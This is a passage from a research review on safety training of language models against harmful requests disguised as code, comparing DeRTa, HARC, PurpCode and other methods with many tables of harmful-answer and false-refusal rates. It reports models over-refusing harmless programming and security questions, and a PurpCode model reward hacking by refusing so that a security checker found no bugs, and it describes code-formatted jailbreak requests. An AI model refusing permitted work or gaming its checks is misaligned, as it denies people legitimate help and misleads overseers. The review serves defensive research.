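| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 68.3% |

Refusal fine-tuning cut Llama's harmful answers to reworded text by a factor of ten, but its harmful answers to code-formatted requests rose by about 10 points. Qwen showed the same pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run and a test built on 100 harmful tasks, so the increases could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement in both models. False refusals of harmless English questions more than doubled in Llama and nearly quadrupled in Qwen. The training evidently made the models more cautious about prose but not about code, as mismatched generalization predicts.

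Preference training on chat can sometimes reduce harmful answers to code-formatted requests. It more than halved them in Llama, but the model also refused almost half of the harmless questions, so it may have just become more likely to refuse anything. In Qwen, harmful answers to code-formatted requests barely changed, and false refusals rose much less.

HARC lowered false refusals and kept most of the coding score, but it helped far less with code requests than with reworded text. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens existing signals, and code requests produced almost none. That may be less true of larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, HARC reduced harmful answers to code requests from 68.8% to 24.2%.

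### Refusal triggers

According to the mismatched generalization account, refusal spreads only to requests near its training examples, but the account doesn't define "near." Xue and colleagues suggest that harmless details can make a new request near enough. They define a refusal trigger as the harmless cues left after removing the harmful intent from a harmful training request. In one of their examples, the harmful request is to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and the trigger is a request to get documents from a filing cabinet legally. Because the training data pairs the whole harmful request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusing with filing cabinets and documents as well as with theft.

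To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones and checked that it would answer them. They then reworded these triggers in three steps, each less similar to the original. The loosest version of the filing cabinet request is only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The main test used a version of Llama 3 that an outside developer had altered to refuse very little. Before the new training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, which isn't surprising because the training included no helpful answers. In a more realistic run, which gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and general helpful examples 0.8, the model refused 71% of the triggers, and 71%, 64% and 45% of the progressively looser versions. Similarity clearly mattered, but the model refused even the loosest versions far more often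 than before training, when it refused 2%.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2's activations. Among everyday harmless questions, those the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results of the rewording test.

The proposed fix is to train the model to answer the triggers. A small set of harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones prevented more false refusals than thousands that didn't. With about 22,000 general harmless examples in its training data, the altered Llama 3 refused 57% of everyday questions. With 248 examples made from the triggers, it refused 21%, though harmful answers on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training. Training on looser versions of the triggers brought false refusals back up to between 55% and 60%.

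The only test close to programming was SQL-1K, a set of harmless tasks involving SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The altered Llama 3 refused 0.8% of them before safety training, 99.1% after training with the general examples, and 5.4% after training with the trigger examples. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement to words like "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous but are routine in SQL.

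That explanation is doubtful for Llama, because it also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, where such words should be rare. It had probably learned to refuse almost anything that didn't resemble its general examples. The explanation fits Qwen better, which refused 74% of the SQL tasks but only 30% of the maths problems. The training method also made a large difference, as Llama refused just 2.1% of the SQL tasks when trained with reinforcement learning on the same general examples.

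### How much single words matter

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of wording more directly in eight models. They took 130 harmful requests that all eight had answered and added one alarming word unrelated to the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took harmless prompts that the models had refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym with no harmful association. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

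These are large effects for a single word, but the researchers chose prompts on which the models were already making mistakes. Words probably matter less when a request is plainly harmful or harmless. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), one model refused 66% of harmful prompts containing alarming words and 59% of those without them, but only 12% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. So models respond to harm itself, and surface cues have a smaller effect that can tip uncertain cases.

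### How surface cues could cause both errors in code

A model that relies partly on such cues could refuse harmless coding requests and comply with harmful ones. Programmers routinely "kill" processes and "drop" database tables, and a model that has learned to associate those words with harm may refuse to help. A harmful program may consist mostly of ordinary operations, such as reading files and sending data over a network. Its harm depends on how the operations fit together and whom they affect, and it may contain none of the words that accompany harmful requests in English.

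Surface cues could also explain why the agents in RedCode rejected risky instructions more often in code than in ordinary language. Neither mismatched generalization nor a completion habit would predict this result. If so, code weakens refusals when it hides familiar cues and strengthens them when it makes the danger more explicit.

If so, adding more refusals in ordinary language could make things worse for programmers without making models much safer. The models would learn to refuse in response to more cues, few of which would help them recognise harmful code. The fine-tuning results of Chua and colleagues fit this prediction, with more false refusals and no reduction in harmful answers to code. But the questions the models wrongly refused were in English. After refusal fine-tuning, Llama solved three fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems and Qwen eight fewer, so neither model had started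 refusing code in general. None of those problems looks dangerous, though, so the results don't show whether the models would refuse harmless coding requests that do.

The evidence for the two errors comes from different experiments. Xue and colleagues tested harmless SQL tasks but no harmful code. Chua and colleagues tested harmful code but included no borderline examples written as code. Zhang and colleagues drew their prompts from chat-safety collections. To show that surface cues cause both errors, an experiment would have to test the same model on harmful and harmless code, changing the alarming words in each without changing what the program does.

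## A training experiment on refusing partway through an answer

The purpose of a harmful function can become clear only after a model has started writing it, so when the model refuses may matter as much as what makes it refuse. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), which teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. (This is not the OpenAI team that developed safe completions.) The models are now old, but the experiment is still the clearest controlled test of whether safety data in ordinary language can protect against code-formatted requests. The researchers kept the source of the data fixed and changed how the model learned from it.

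### Why refusals come at the start

In ordinary safety data, words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" nearly always come at the start of the answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues call this refusal position bias. A model trained on such data has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, and gets no practice at refusing partway through an answer. The researchers looked for refusal words in two Llama 3 chat models' answers to 800 harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model used one within the first five tokens 478 times, and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and two.

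*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens even though the training examples contain whole refusals. After the words "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training can predict much of what follows. If a model gives the next token of the desired answer a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. An opening "Sorry" with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. Most of the learning therefore happens in the first few words.

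Lyu and colleagues assume in their proof that later tokens become almost certain. When they measured two Llama models, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the model still learns something from later tokens. They give program code as the standard example of text whose beginning nearly determines the rest. If that's right, a model may be especially likely to finish a harmful program once it has started, which is close to the code-completion hypothesis.

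### The two terms of the loss

Each DeRTa safety example consists of a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat{r}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat{r}_{<k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{r}|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat{r}_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the safety examples. The notation $\hat{r}_{<k}$ means the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$.

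The left-hand term, or harmful-opening term, trains the model to continue with a full refusal after seeing a request and the opening of a harmful answer. If the opening is empty, this is standard refusal training. The right-hand term, or every-position term, makes "sorry" more likely as the next word at every point in the harmful answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model one example of switching from harm to refusal under the harmful-opening term and 200 under the every-position term. Neither term rewards the model for producing the harmful text, which serves only as context.

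The every-position term should be powerful. In the middle of a fluent harmful answer, "sorry" is a very unlikely next word, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and each position initially gets nearly the full push. The term may be too powerful in some settings. When the researchers trained all the weights of their smaller models, they used a 95% dropout rate for the "sorry" token, presumably to stop this term from dominating.

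### The data and the tests

The training data had 3,000 safety examples and 60,000 general examples to keep the model helpful. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, and the harmful answers came from a Llama model that the researchers had deliberately made harmful.

The researchers also gave other copies of the same models standard safety training. Each DeRTa example contains two answers, so they doubled the standard set to 6,000 safety examples to make the comparison fair. Most of the models had no earlier instruction tuning, so another developer's refusal training couldn't affect their results.

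The test used 200 harmful questions from two public collections and put them to the models in several adversarial forms, including the code format of Ren and colleagues. People graded the answers and counted one as harmful only if it gave specific information that someone could use. A partial answer that was no use for the harmful task counted as safe, which could make a method that stops answers midway look safer than it is. But the results hardly changed when the researchers applied a stricter rule that allowed no harmful steps.

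### Results on code-formatted requests

The table shows how often Llama 3 70B gave harmful answers. The right-hand column is for harmful requests that the model receives as ordinary text to continue.

| Training | Code-formatted requests | Text to continue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard safety training | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| With the harmful-opening term | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| With the every-position term | 28.0% | 5.0% |
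| With both terms | 21.5% | 4.0% |

The harmful-opening term made a large difference on text but none on code, where the two-point rise is four requests. Training the model to recover from a harmful opening in English didn't carry over to code, as mismatched generalization would predict. The effect of the every-position term did carry over, although it used the same 3,000 ordinary-language examples. The further drop from 28.0% to 21.5% is 13 requests out of 200 and could be chance.

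DeRTa also made refusals more likely to come partway through an answer. After standard training, 20% of refusals came later than the start of the answer, compared with 50% to 55% for the versions of DeRTa. With the every-position term, 22.3% of answers contained a refusal after the thirtieth token.

Code-formatted requests were much harder for the other defences in the comparison to stop, and the best of these defences left a harmful-answer rate of 73.0%. DeRTa lowered the rate from 67.0% to 32.0% in Mistral's 8×7B model. In Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B, which had already had extensive safety training, it lowered the rate from 80.5% to 5.5%. The smaller models often couldn't follow the code-formatted requests, so the paper reports no code results for them.

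These results are good evidence that safety data in ordinary language can reduce harmful answers to code-formatted requests, but weaker evidence that the models learned to recognise harm in code. The researchers didn't test harmless requests in the same code format, so the models may have learned to say "sorry" whenever a prompt looked strange. Training with the every-position term could plausibly have produced either result.

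### Why preference training didn't help

DeRTa uses harmful answers and standard safety training doesn't, so DeRTa's gain might come from training on them rather than from its loss function. To check this, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, on the same refusals and harmful answers. DPO reduced harmful answers to most kinds of disguised request but didn't improve the results on code.

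Harmful answers alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair to DPO. DPO also needs a worse answer for each of the 60,000 harmless requests, and the researchers got these from a very small model with half a billion parameters. So about 95% of the pairs trained the model to prefer a good answer over a poor one, and only about 5% concerned safety.

In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, the preference training that helped with code in Llama but barely in Qwen was also DPO. All 3,000 of its pairs were about safety, which may be part of the reason it did better there. (Their appendix describes the harmfulness figures as average judge scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they aren't strictly shares of requests.)

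### False refusals and the 200-example remedy

DeRTa made Llama 3 70B much more likely to refuse harmless questions. The model's false refusal rate on XSTest was 64.0%, compared with 18.8% under standard training. The researchers then added 200 XSTest examples to the training data and tested on the rest.

| Training | Harmful answers, average of six tests | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|
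| Standard safety training | 70.6% | 18.8% |
| DeRTa | 8.8% | 64.0% |
| DeRTa with 200 borderline examples | 13.2% | 18.0% |

This looks like an excellent trade: safety fell by 4.4 points, and nearly all the extra false refusals disappeared. The result also suggests that the safety gain wasn't only due to a general reluctance to answer, since most of it remained when the model became less cautious.

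But the added examples came from XSTest, the same collection as the test questions. XSTest's 250 harmless questions fall into ten types of 25 similar questions each, so the test questions probably resembled the training ones closely. If all 200 added examples were harmless, only 50 harmless questions were left for testing, and the 18.0% refusal rate represents nine refusals. The true rate could then plausibly be from 10% to 31%. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) treated the same kind of overlap as contamination and retrained a rival defence without the XSTest data before comparing it with its own.

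The general idea still seems sound, and it fits the results Xue and colleagues got from their trigger examples. But the DeRTa result doesn't show that 200 English questions would prevent refusals of legitimate code requests.

The paper also doesn't give the harmful-answer rate for code after the remedy. The rate rose by an average of 4.4 points over six tests, or about 26 points in total. If the other five rates stayed the same, the code rate would have gone from 21.5% to about 48%. That's an extreme case, but the most impressive code results all come from models without the remedy.

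### The cost to other abilities

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues measured helpfulness with school maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and a chat test that GPT-4 graded. The first score in each cell is from before DeRTa training. If the model had no earlier instruction tuning, the first score is from after standard safety training instead.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
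| Llama 3 70B | 78.6 → 77.6 | 70.2 → 70.4 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, Meta's chat version | 91.6 → 89.0 | 78.4 → 77.6 | 97.8 → 94.3 |
| Mistral 8×7B | 55.0 → 55.8 | 63.0 → 63.6 | 92.0 → 91.7 |

The changes are small for the two models that started without instruction tuning. Meta's chat version, which had the best result on code, lost a little on all three tests. This case is closest to what a developer would do with a finished model, so its losses probably deserve more weight.

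None of the three is a programming test, so we can't tell from the scores whether DeRTa made the models write worse code or start apologizing in the middle of legitimate programs. The second possibility is a particular concern because DeRTa teaches models to break off partway through an answer.

HumanEval would have helped answer the first question but might not have detected false refusals. Chua and colleagues tested a defence called RepBend that made Qwen refuse every harmless XSTest question, yet the model's HumanEval score rose slightly, from 64.0% to 64.6%.

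### An outside retest

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared DeRTa with their own method, *HumorReject*, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with harmless jokes. They used weights supplied by one of DeRTa's inventors and tested the smaller models for which the original DeRTa paper had no code results. The table restates their safety and compliance rates as rates of harmful answers and false refusals. "Harmful openings" is a separate method that resembles DeRTa's harmful-opening term. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content.

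| Defence | Llama 3 8B, code | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Mistral 7B, code | Mistral 7B, XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65% | 4.8% | 93% | 2.8% |
| Harmful openings | 21% | 39.6% | 92% | 62.0% |
| DeRTa | 34% | 27.6% | 74% | 74.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 11% | 4.4% | 16% | 3.6% |
| HumorReject | 23% | 5.2% | 2% | 6.0% |

The retest supports both main findings about DeRTa, that it reduces harmful answers to code-formatted requests and that it causes many false refusals. But the safety gains were smaller than in the original experiment, and the Mistral result was poor on both safety and false refusals.

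In Llama, training on harmful openings did better on code than DeRTa, whereas the original ablation showed no benefit from harmful openings alone. The every-position term may therefore be less essential than the ablation suggests, though the two versions used different data and starting models, and Wu and colleagues tested only 100 requests.

There's also some doubt about the baseline, because Wu and colleagues compared everything with instruction-tuned models, while the original small DeRTa models started from models without instruction tuning. In the retest, DeRTa's version of Mistral scored 39.6% on knowledge questions, ten points below the undefended model. In the original paper, Mistral 7B scored about 40% with or without DeRTa, so the gap may come from the starting model.

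Circuit breakers look much better than DeRTa in this table, but they had a drawback that XSTest did not detect. When a harmful request came just before a knowledge question, Llama's score fell from 54.8% to 25.8% and Mistral's from 45.4% to zero. With DeRTa, their scores fell by 4 and 12 points in the same test. Chua and colleagues also found that circuit breakers helped much less on code, where they reduced Llama's harmfulness only from 35.0% to 27.7%. HumorReject's own results may be somewhat inflated because half of its test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied its harmful training requests.

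### Later methods

Several later methods also let a model change course partway through an answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to produce a special marker that discards what it has written and starts again. In one of the paper's examples, the model discards an answer that was already safe, and in another it fails to discard an unsafe one. A related method marks the type of violation and rewrites only the harmful part, but *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) found that training on that method's data made general answers much worse. A judge preferred the resulting model's answers 28.2% of the time and a normally trained model's answers 71.8% of the time.

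The model in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) drafts an answer and checks it before replying. It can therefore base a refusal on the content of the draft, which a model that refuses at the first word doesn't have, and the user never sees a harmful draft. It answered 96.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64.0% for a preference-trained model.

Tian and colleagues applied the idea of training on the whole refusal to a different problem, keeping a model safe when a customer fine-tunes it on harmful data. They found that after harmful fine-tuning, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal for 32 of their test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

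At every training step, their defence, SafeHold, adds a loss on eight harmful requests written in ordinary language. Across five models and three sets of malicious-code requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 95.1% without the defence to 23.1% with it. When the researchers trained only the first word of the refusal, the rate was 61.7%. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 2.7%, and the average HumanEval score was 48.4%, compared with 42.0% for the original models.

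These results suggest that very little text can protect against malicious-code requests, but they look fragile. Doubling or halving the weight on the refusals raised the average harmful-answer rate in all five models. The coding gain is also hard to interpret, because Tian and colleagues measured 37.2% on HumanEval for the original Llama-3.1-8B, while Chua and colleagues measured 62.2% for the same model. This large difference probably comes from how the tests extracted and ran the code, which might also explain part of SafeHold's gain.

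Experiments by Chua and colleagues also give evidence on whether refusing partway is what protects against code-formatted requests. They trained some models only on signals that appear while the model reads the request, and others only on signals that appear while it writes the answer. For code-formatted requests, training on signals from the answer worked better than training on signals from the request in Llama (22% against 27%, where lower is better) but worse in Qwen (33% against 27%). Learning to notice harm during the answer may help, but it doesn't seem to be the only way to close the gap.

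HARC followed by DPO, with all the safety data in ordinary language, gave their best results on code, apart from RepBend in Qwen, which refused every harmless XSTest question. In Llama, harmfulness on code-formatted requests fell from 35.0% to 6.0%, while false refusals on XSTest stayed at about 10% and the HumanEval score fell from 62.2% to 59.8%. In Qwen, harmfulness fell from 41.7% to 19.0%, with fewer false refusals and no change on HumanEval. Text-only safety data can therefore substantially reduce harmfulness on code-formatted requests without the false refusals that DeRTa caused on XSTest. On a second test of false refusals, however, Llama's rate rose from 7.4% to 19.5%.

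Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, were more pessimistic. They compared three training methods in three models, and no method met all of their goals for refusal: that it not depend on a few fragile components, that it preserve general ability, and that it be easy to correct with small edits.

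## Training experiments that use safety data about code

DeRTa and HARC both used safety data in ordinary language. Code-domain safety data instead teaches a model directly which coding requests to refuse and which to fulfil. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed open recipe for this kind of training, along with the data and code. The team developed it at the University of Illinois for an Amazon competition, where it won the prize for defending teams.

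The recipe trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests for malicious code, and to write code without exploitable bugs when a request is harmless. Only the first aim concerns harmlessness, but the two are hard to separate because a single training run covers both and can reward a refusal under either.

### How the recipe checks an answer

PurpCode relies on automatic checks to decide what the model learns from at both stages of training. Liu and colleagues look for security bugs with CodeGuru, an Amazon program that analyses code without executing it, and fail any answer with a problem of medium severity or worse. They test whether ordinary programs are correct by running them.

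A language model judges whether an answer helps with an attack. The judge's instructions allow general security education but forbid working malicious code and detailed attack instructions, even with a disclaimer. To detect false refusals, another judge prompt classifies answers to basic security questions as appropriate, refused, irrelevant or unsafe, and only appropriate answers pass.

For malicious requests, the researchers used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge in training and Llama-3.3-70B in testing, so the model wasn't trained to satisfy the judge that tested it. They were less careful with CodeGuru, which supplied both the training reward and several of the test scores, so some of the improvement in those scores may come from learning what CodeGuru flags. That can't explain all of the improvement, since the model also improved greatly on CodeLMSec, a test that uses a different analyser.

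### Rule learning

The first stage, rule learning, is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model mostly writes itself. Each prompt comes with a safety policy and a list of steps for reasoning about the request. For coding prompts, the researchers add notes only on the weaknesses that the task is likely to produce, because a standard public catalogue lists 943 types of software weakness, too many to include every time.

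The model first analyses what the user wants and what could go wrong, then answers, refuses, or helps with only the safe part. For example, if someone asks for code to load a YAML settings file, the model should mention the risk of unchecked input in its analysis and use the library's safe loading function in the program.

The researchers collect eight answers to each prompt and keep one that passes the checks, if any do. They then remove the detailed notes and fine-tune the model on the prompt, a short reminder of the policy, and the chosen answer, so the model has to produce the relevant rule without seeing it. This follows OpenAI's earlier method of teaching models to reason about a written safety policy, but includes far more detail about code.

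### Reinforcement learning and the reward for refusing

In the second stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt and the checks score them. The update compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below, and the answer's advantage, $A_i$, sets how strongly. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

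Liu and colleagues first gave the model a reward of 1 for passing every check and 0 for failing any. On prompts meant to test secure coding, the model learned to earn the reward by refusing. CodeGuru can't find a bug in an answer with no code, so a refusal earned as much as a carefully written program. The researchers call this reward hacking, the usual term for scoring well without doing the intended task.

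They responded by giving the full reward on these prompts only to answers that contained code and passed the security check. A refusal without code earned 0.8, and vulnerable code still earned nothing. They kept some reward for refusals because some coding requests deserve a refusal, and because they considered refusing better than handing over vulnerable code.

A reward of 0.8 for refusing is still high. If the model's code has a probability $p$ of being secure, writing it earns $p$ on average, which is more than the reward for refusing only when $p$ is above 0.8. Before training, the smaller of the two models that Liu and colleagues trained wrote secure code for 64.9% of the prompts in one test, so at that rate refusing would have earned it a higher average reward.

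The group comparison gives the same result. Suppose three answers to a prompt are a secure program, a refusal and a vulnerable program, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so training encourages the refusal as well as the secure program. The refusal falls below average only when most of the other answers are secure programs. The 0.8 reward therefore removes the tie between refusing and writing secure code, but it doesn't discourage refusals until the model is good at secure coding.

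The other training tasks probably helped a lot to prevent false refusals. A refusal gets no reward on an ordinary coding problem, because it passes no tests, and none on a basic security question. The controlled experiments don't vary the 0.8 or leave out these tasks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### The data mix

The table gives the approximate number of training prompts of each type for the larger model.

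| Type of prompt | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding tasks likely to produce security bugs | 12,000 | 78,000 |
| Requests for help with attacks | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary coding problems | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

Requests for help with attacks make up a quarter of the rule-learning data but under 6% of the reinforcement learning prompts. Ordinary coding problems and security questions, which the model should nearly always help with, make up 40% of the reinforcement learning prompts. DeRTa's training data, by contrast, had no examples aimed at false refusals until the researchers added some from XSTest.

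About 21,000 of PurpCode's security-bug prompts contain harmless code for the model to continue. The danger in these prompts is that the model will introduce a bug, and the right response is usually a secure program. The requests for help with attacks come mainly from user conversations and existing safety datasets, and many are for instructions rather than a program. PurpCode therefore provides evidence about malicious requests in ordinary language, but very little about whether a model would refuse to finish a harmful function.

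### Two tests of false refusals in coding

PurpCode's evaluation includes two large sets of borderline examples about computing, which earlier experiments lacked. The older set comes from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2*, in which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring the false refusal rate separately for each kind of risk. For cyberattacks, they wrote prompts on security and related technical subjects that sound suspicious but have no malicious purpose. Liu and colleagues used 750 of these prompts but replaced the original keyword detector with their own judge, so their scores aren't comparable with Meta's.

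In Meta's early results, several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. It also refused real attack requests much more reliably than the earlier CodeLlama models, and almost as reliably as the best models of the time.

Liu and colleagues built the other set, XSCode, to get short prompts about ordinary programming. They generated around 5,000 candidates containing words associated with security weaknesses, then used a language model to remove those that sounded unnatural or asked for a particular level of security. Six graduate students chose 589 of the roughly 3,000 that remained. The selection took 24 hours of work in total, or about half a minute per candidate.

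The instructions for generating XSCode's prompts ruled out security tools such as scanners, because attackers can use them too. The set therefore covers application developers better than security engineers, whose requests are the hardest to distinguish from malicious ones. An answer counts as a success only if the model doesn't refuse and CodeGuru finds no problem in the code, so a score of 84% could mean that the model refused 16% of the prompts, or that it refused none and wrote insecure code for 16%.

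### The comparison at 14 billion parameters

In their main controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with versions of it trained with PurpCode and two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Test | Start | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rule learning | PurpCode, final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack requests handled safely | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
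| Harmless CyberSecEval prompts answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| XSCode | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 93.4% | 96.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

The final PurpCode model left about 16 of the 750 harmless CyberSecEval prompts without an appropriate answer, compared with about 74 before training. It did about as well on coding problems as before, solving about four more tasks on HumanEval+ and eight fewer on MBPP+, a net loss of four out of 542. The loss on MBPP+ was 17 tasks after rule learning, which is less likely to be noise, and reinforcement learning recovered only about half of it.

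SafeCoder did much worse. It left nearly three quarters of the harmless CyberSecEval prompts unanswered and solved about 51 fewer HumanEval+ tasks than the starting model. Liu and colleagues conclude that its apparent safety comes largely from refusing too much, and the security tests support this. After training, its score rose from 39.6% to 97.9% on CodeLMSec, which checks code for flaws, but fell from 48% to 20% on CWEval, where a program must be both secure and correct. A model could produce that pattern by writing very little code, as in the reward problem.

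Refusal may not be the only reason, however. The judge also counts irrelevant answers as failures, so a model that could no longer follow instructions would score low without refusing anything. The researchers also thank one of ProSec's inventors for helping to set up that method, but mention no such help with SafeCoder. SafeCoder might have done better if its own developers had set it up.

### Why SafeCoder and ProSec are poor yardsticks for refusal training

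SafeCoder and ProSec were both designed to train models to write secure code, not to refuse requests. SafeCoder uses contrasting examples of secure and insecure code, and ProSec uses synthetic coding tasks based on known weaknesses. Young and Moody complain that researchers often confuse secure coding with refusal.

After ProSec training, the model wrote more secure code and answered more harmless prompts, but it handled only 82.5% of attack requests safely, down from 99.1%. Practice at writing code in response to security-related prompts may have made it more willing to help with attacks. The model scored almost as well as PurpCode on XSCode. Since ProSec has no component aimed at false refusals, much of the improvement on XSCode probably comes from more secure code.

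PurpCode clearly gives a better combination of results than these two methods. But to learn whether its refusal training does unusually little harm to coding help, we'd need to compare it with other refusal training, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the same malicious and harmless requests.

### False refusals after rule learning at 32 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which they treat as the main version of PurpCode.

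| Test | Start | Rule learning | Final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack requests handled safely | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Harmless CyberSecEval prompts answered | 84.4% | 62.5% | 92.7% |
| XSCode | 86.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| MBPP+ | 75.1% | 74.9% | 74.1% |

Rule learning made this model handle about 19 more of the 1,000 attack requests safely, but it also made the model answer about 164 fewer of the 750 harmless CyberSecEval prompts appropriately. That seems like a very bad tradeoff for people who work in computer security.

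The loss in coding help barely showed up on the usual tests. Scores fell by four tasks on HumanEval+, about one task on MBPP+, and two points each on XSTest and XSCode.

After reinforcement learning, the final model answered more harmless prompts than the starting model and kept most of the small safety gain. This is encouraging evidence that rewarding helpful answers can undo false refusals introduced by fine-tuning. But rule learning had increased false refusals in this model and reduced them in the 14-billion-parameter model, so developers can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a larger one.

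### Testing the claim of low cost

Liu and colleagues describe PurpCode's effect on utility as minimal, and their figures support this for the models they trained. But the training had almost no room to improve refusals. The 14-billion-parameter model already handled 991 of the 1,000 attack requests safely, so training could have added at most nine. The other companies' models in their evaluation scored between 96.8% and 99.7% on the same test, which the researchers call saturated.

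At 14 billion parameters, the number of unsafe answers on this test rose from about 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to randomness. The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but chance variation in a single training run might. Whatever the cause, the final model was more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests about security, so the fall in false refusals is not surprising.

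In the evaluations, every model received the same instructions, which listed the kinds of code and advice it must not give. These instructions may account for part of the starting model's near-perfect safety score. They may also have lowered its coding scores and made it refuse more harmless requests, in which case the comparison would understate how much training reduced helpfulness.

There is some evidence that such instructions can hurt coding performance. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, found that telling OpenAI's o3 to write secure code lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 6.2 points, and lowered the smaller o4-mini's by 4.1. Training models with their own secure-coding method changed LiveCodeBench scores by between −6.8% and +2%, so training also lowers scores in some models. Testing the starting PurpCode model without the safety instructions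 would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-parameter model with a different method for selecting prompts. The comparison suggests how much the results depend on details of the training run.

| Test | PurpCode's selection method | Alternative method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack requests handled safely | 96.2% | 99.2% |
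| Harmless CyberSecEval prompts answered | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The alternative run kept the starting model's safety score, but it answered fewer harmless prompts than the run Liu and colleagues chose. Its HumanEval+ score was slightly below the starting score, while the chosen run's was slightly above. This pattern looks like a trade-off, but one pair of runs can't establish that. The comparison also shows that a change in how researchers select prompts can move HumanEval+ by six tasks, which is more than PurpCode's reported gain.

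PurpCode's gains in secure coding are also less certain than its CodeLMSec result suggests. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 39.6% to 98.4% on that benchmark, but only from 48% to 52% on CWEval. All the CWEval scores are multiples of four percentage points, which suggests a set of 25 tasks and a gain of one task.

Wang and colleagues also ran PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model on CWEval, this time in several programming languages. Only 30.9% of its answers were both correct and secure, and 64.1% of its correct programs were secure, so about 48% of its programs must have been correct. Other models of similar size did much better, but they were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Wang and colleagues didn't test the model PurpCode was trained from, so these results don't show that safety training lowered PurpCode's scores.

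### What happens when there is room for a large gain

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team at Illinois, started with models that refused less often. On average, open models refused between 2.5% and 49% of its malicious coding prompts. Fine-tuning some of these models on about 10,000 examples raised refusals by as much as 36%, and by up to 32.4% on other researchers' malicious prompts, which the models hadn't trained on.

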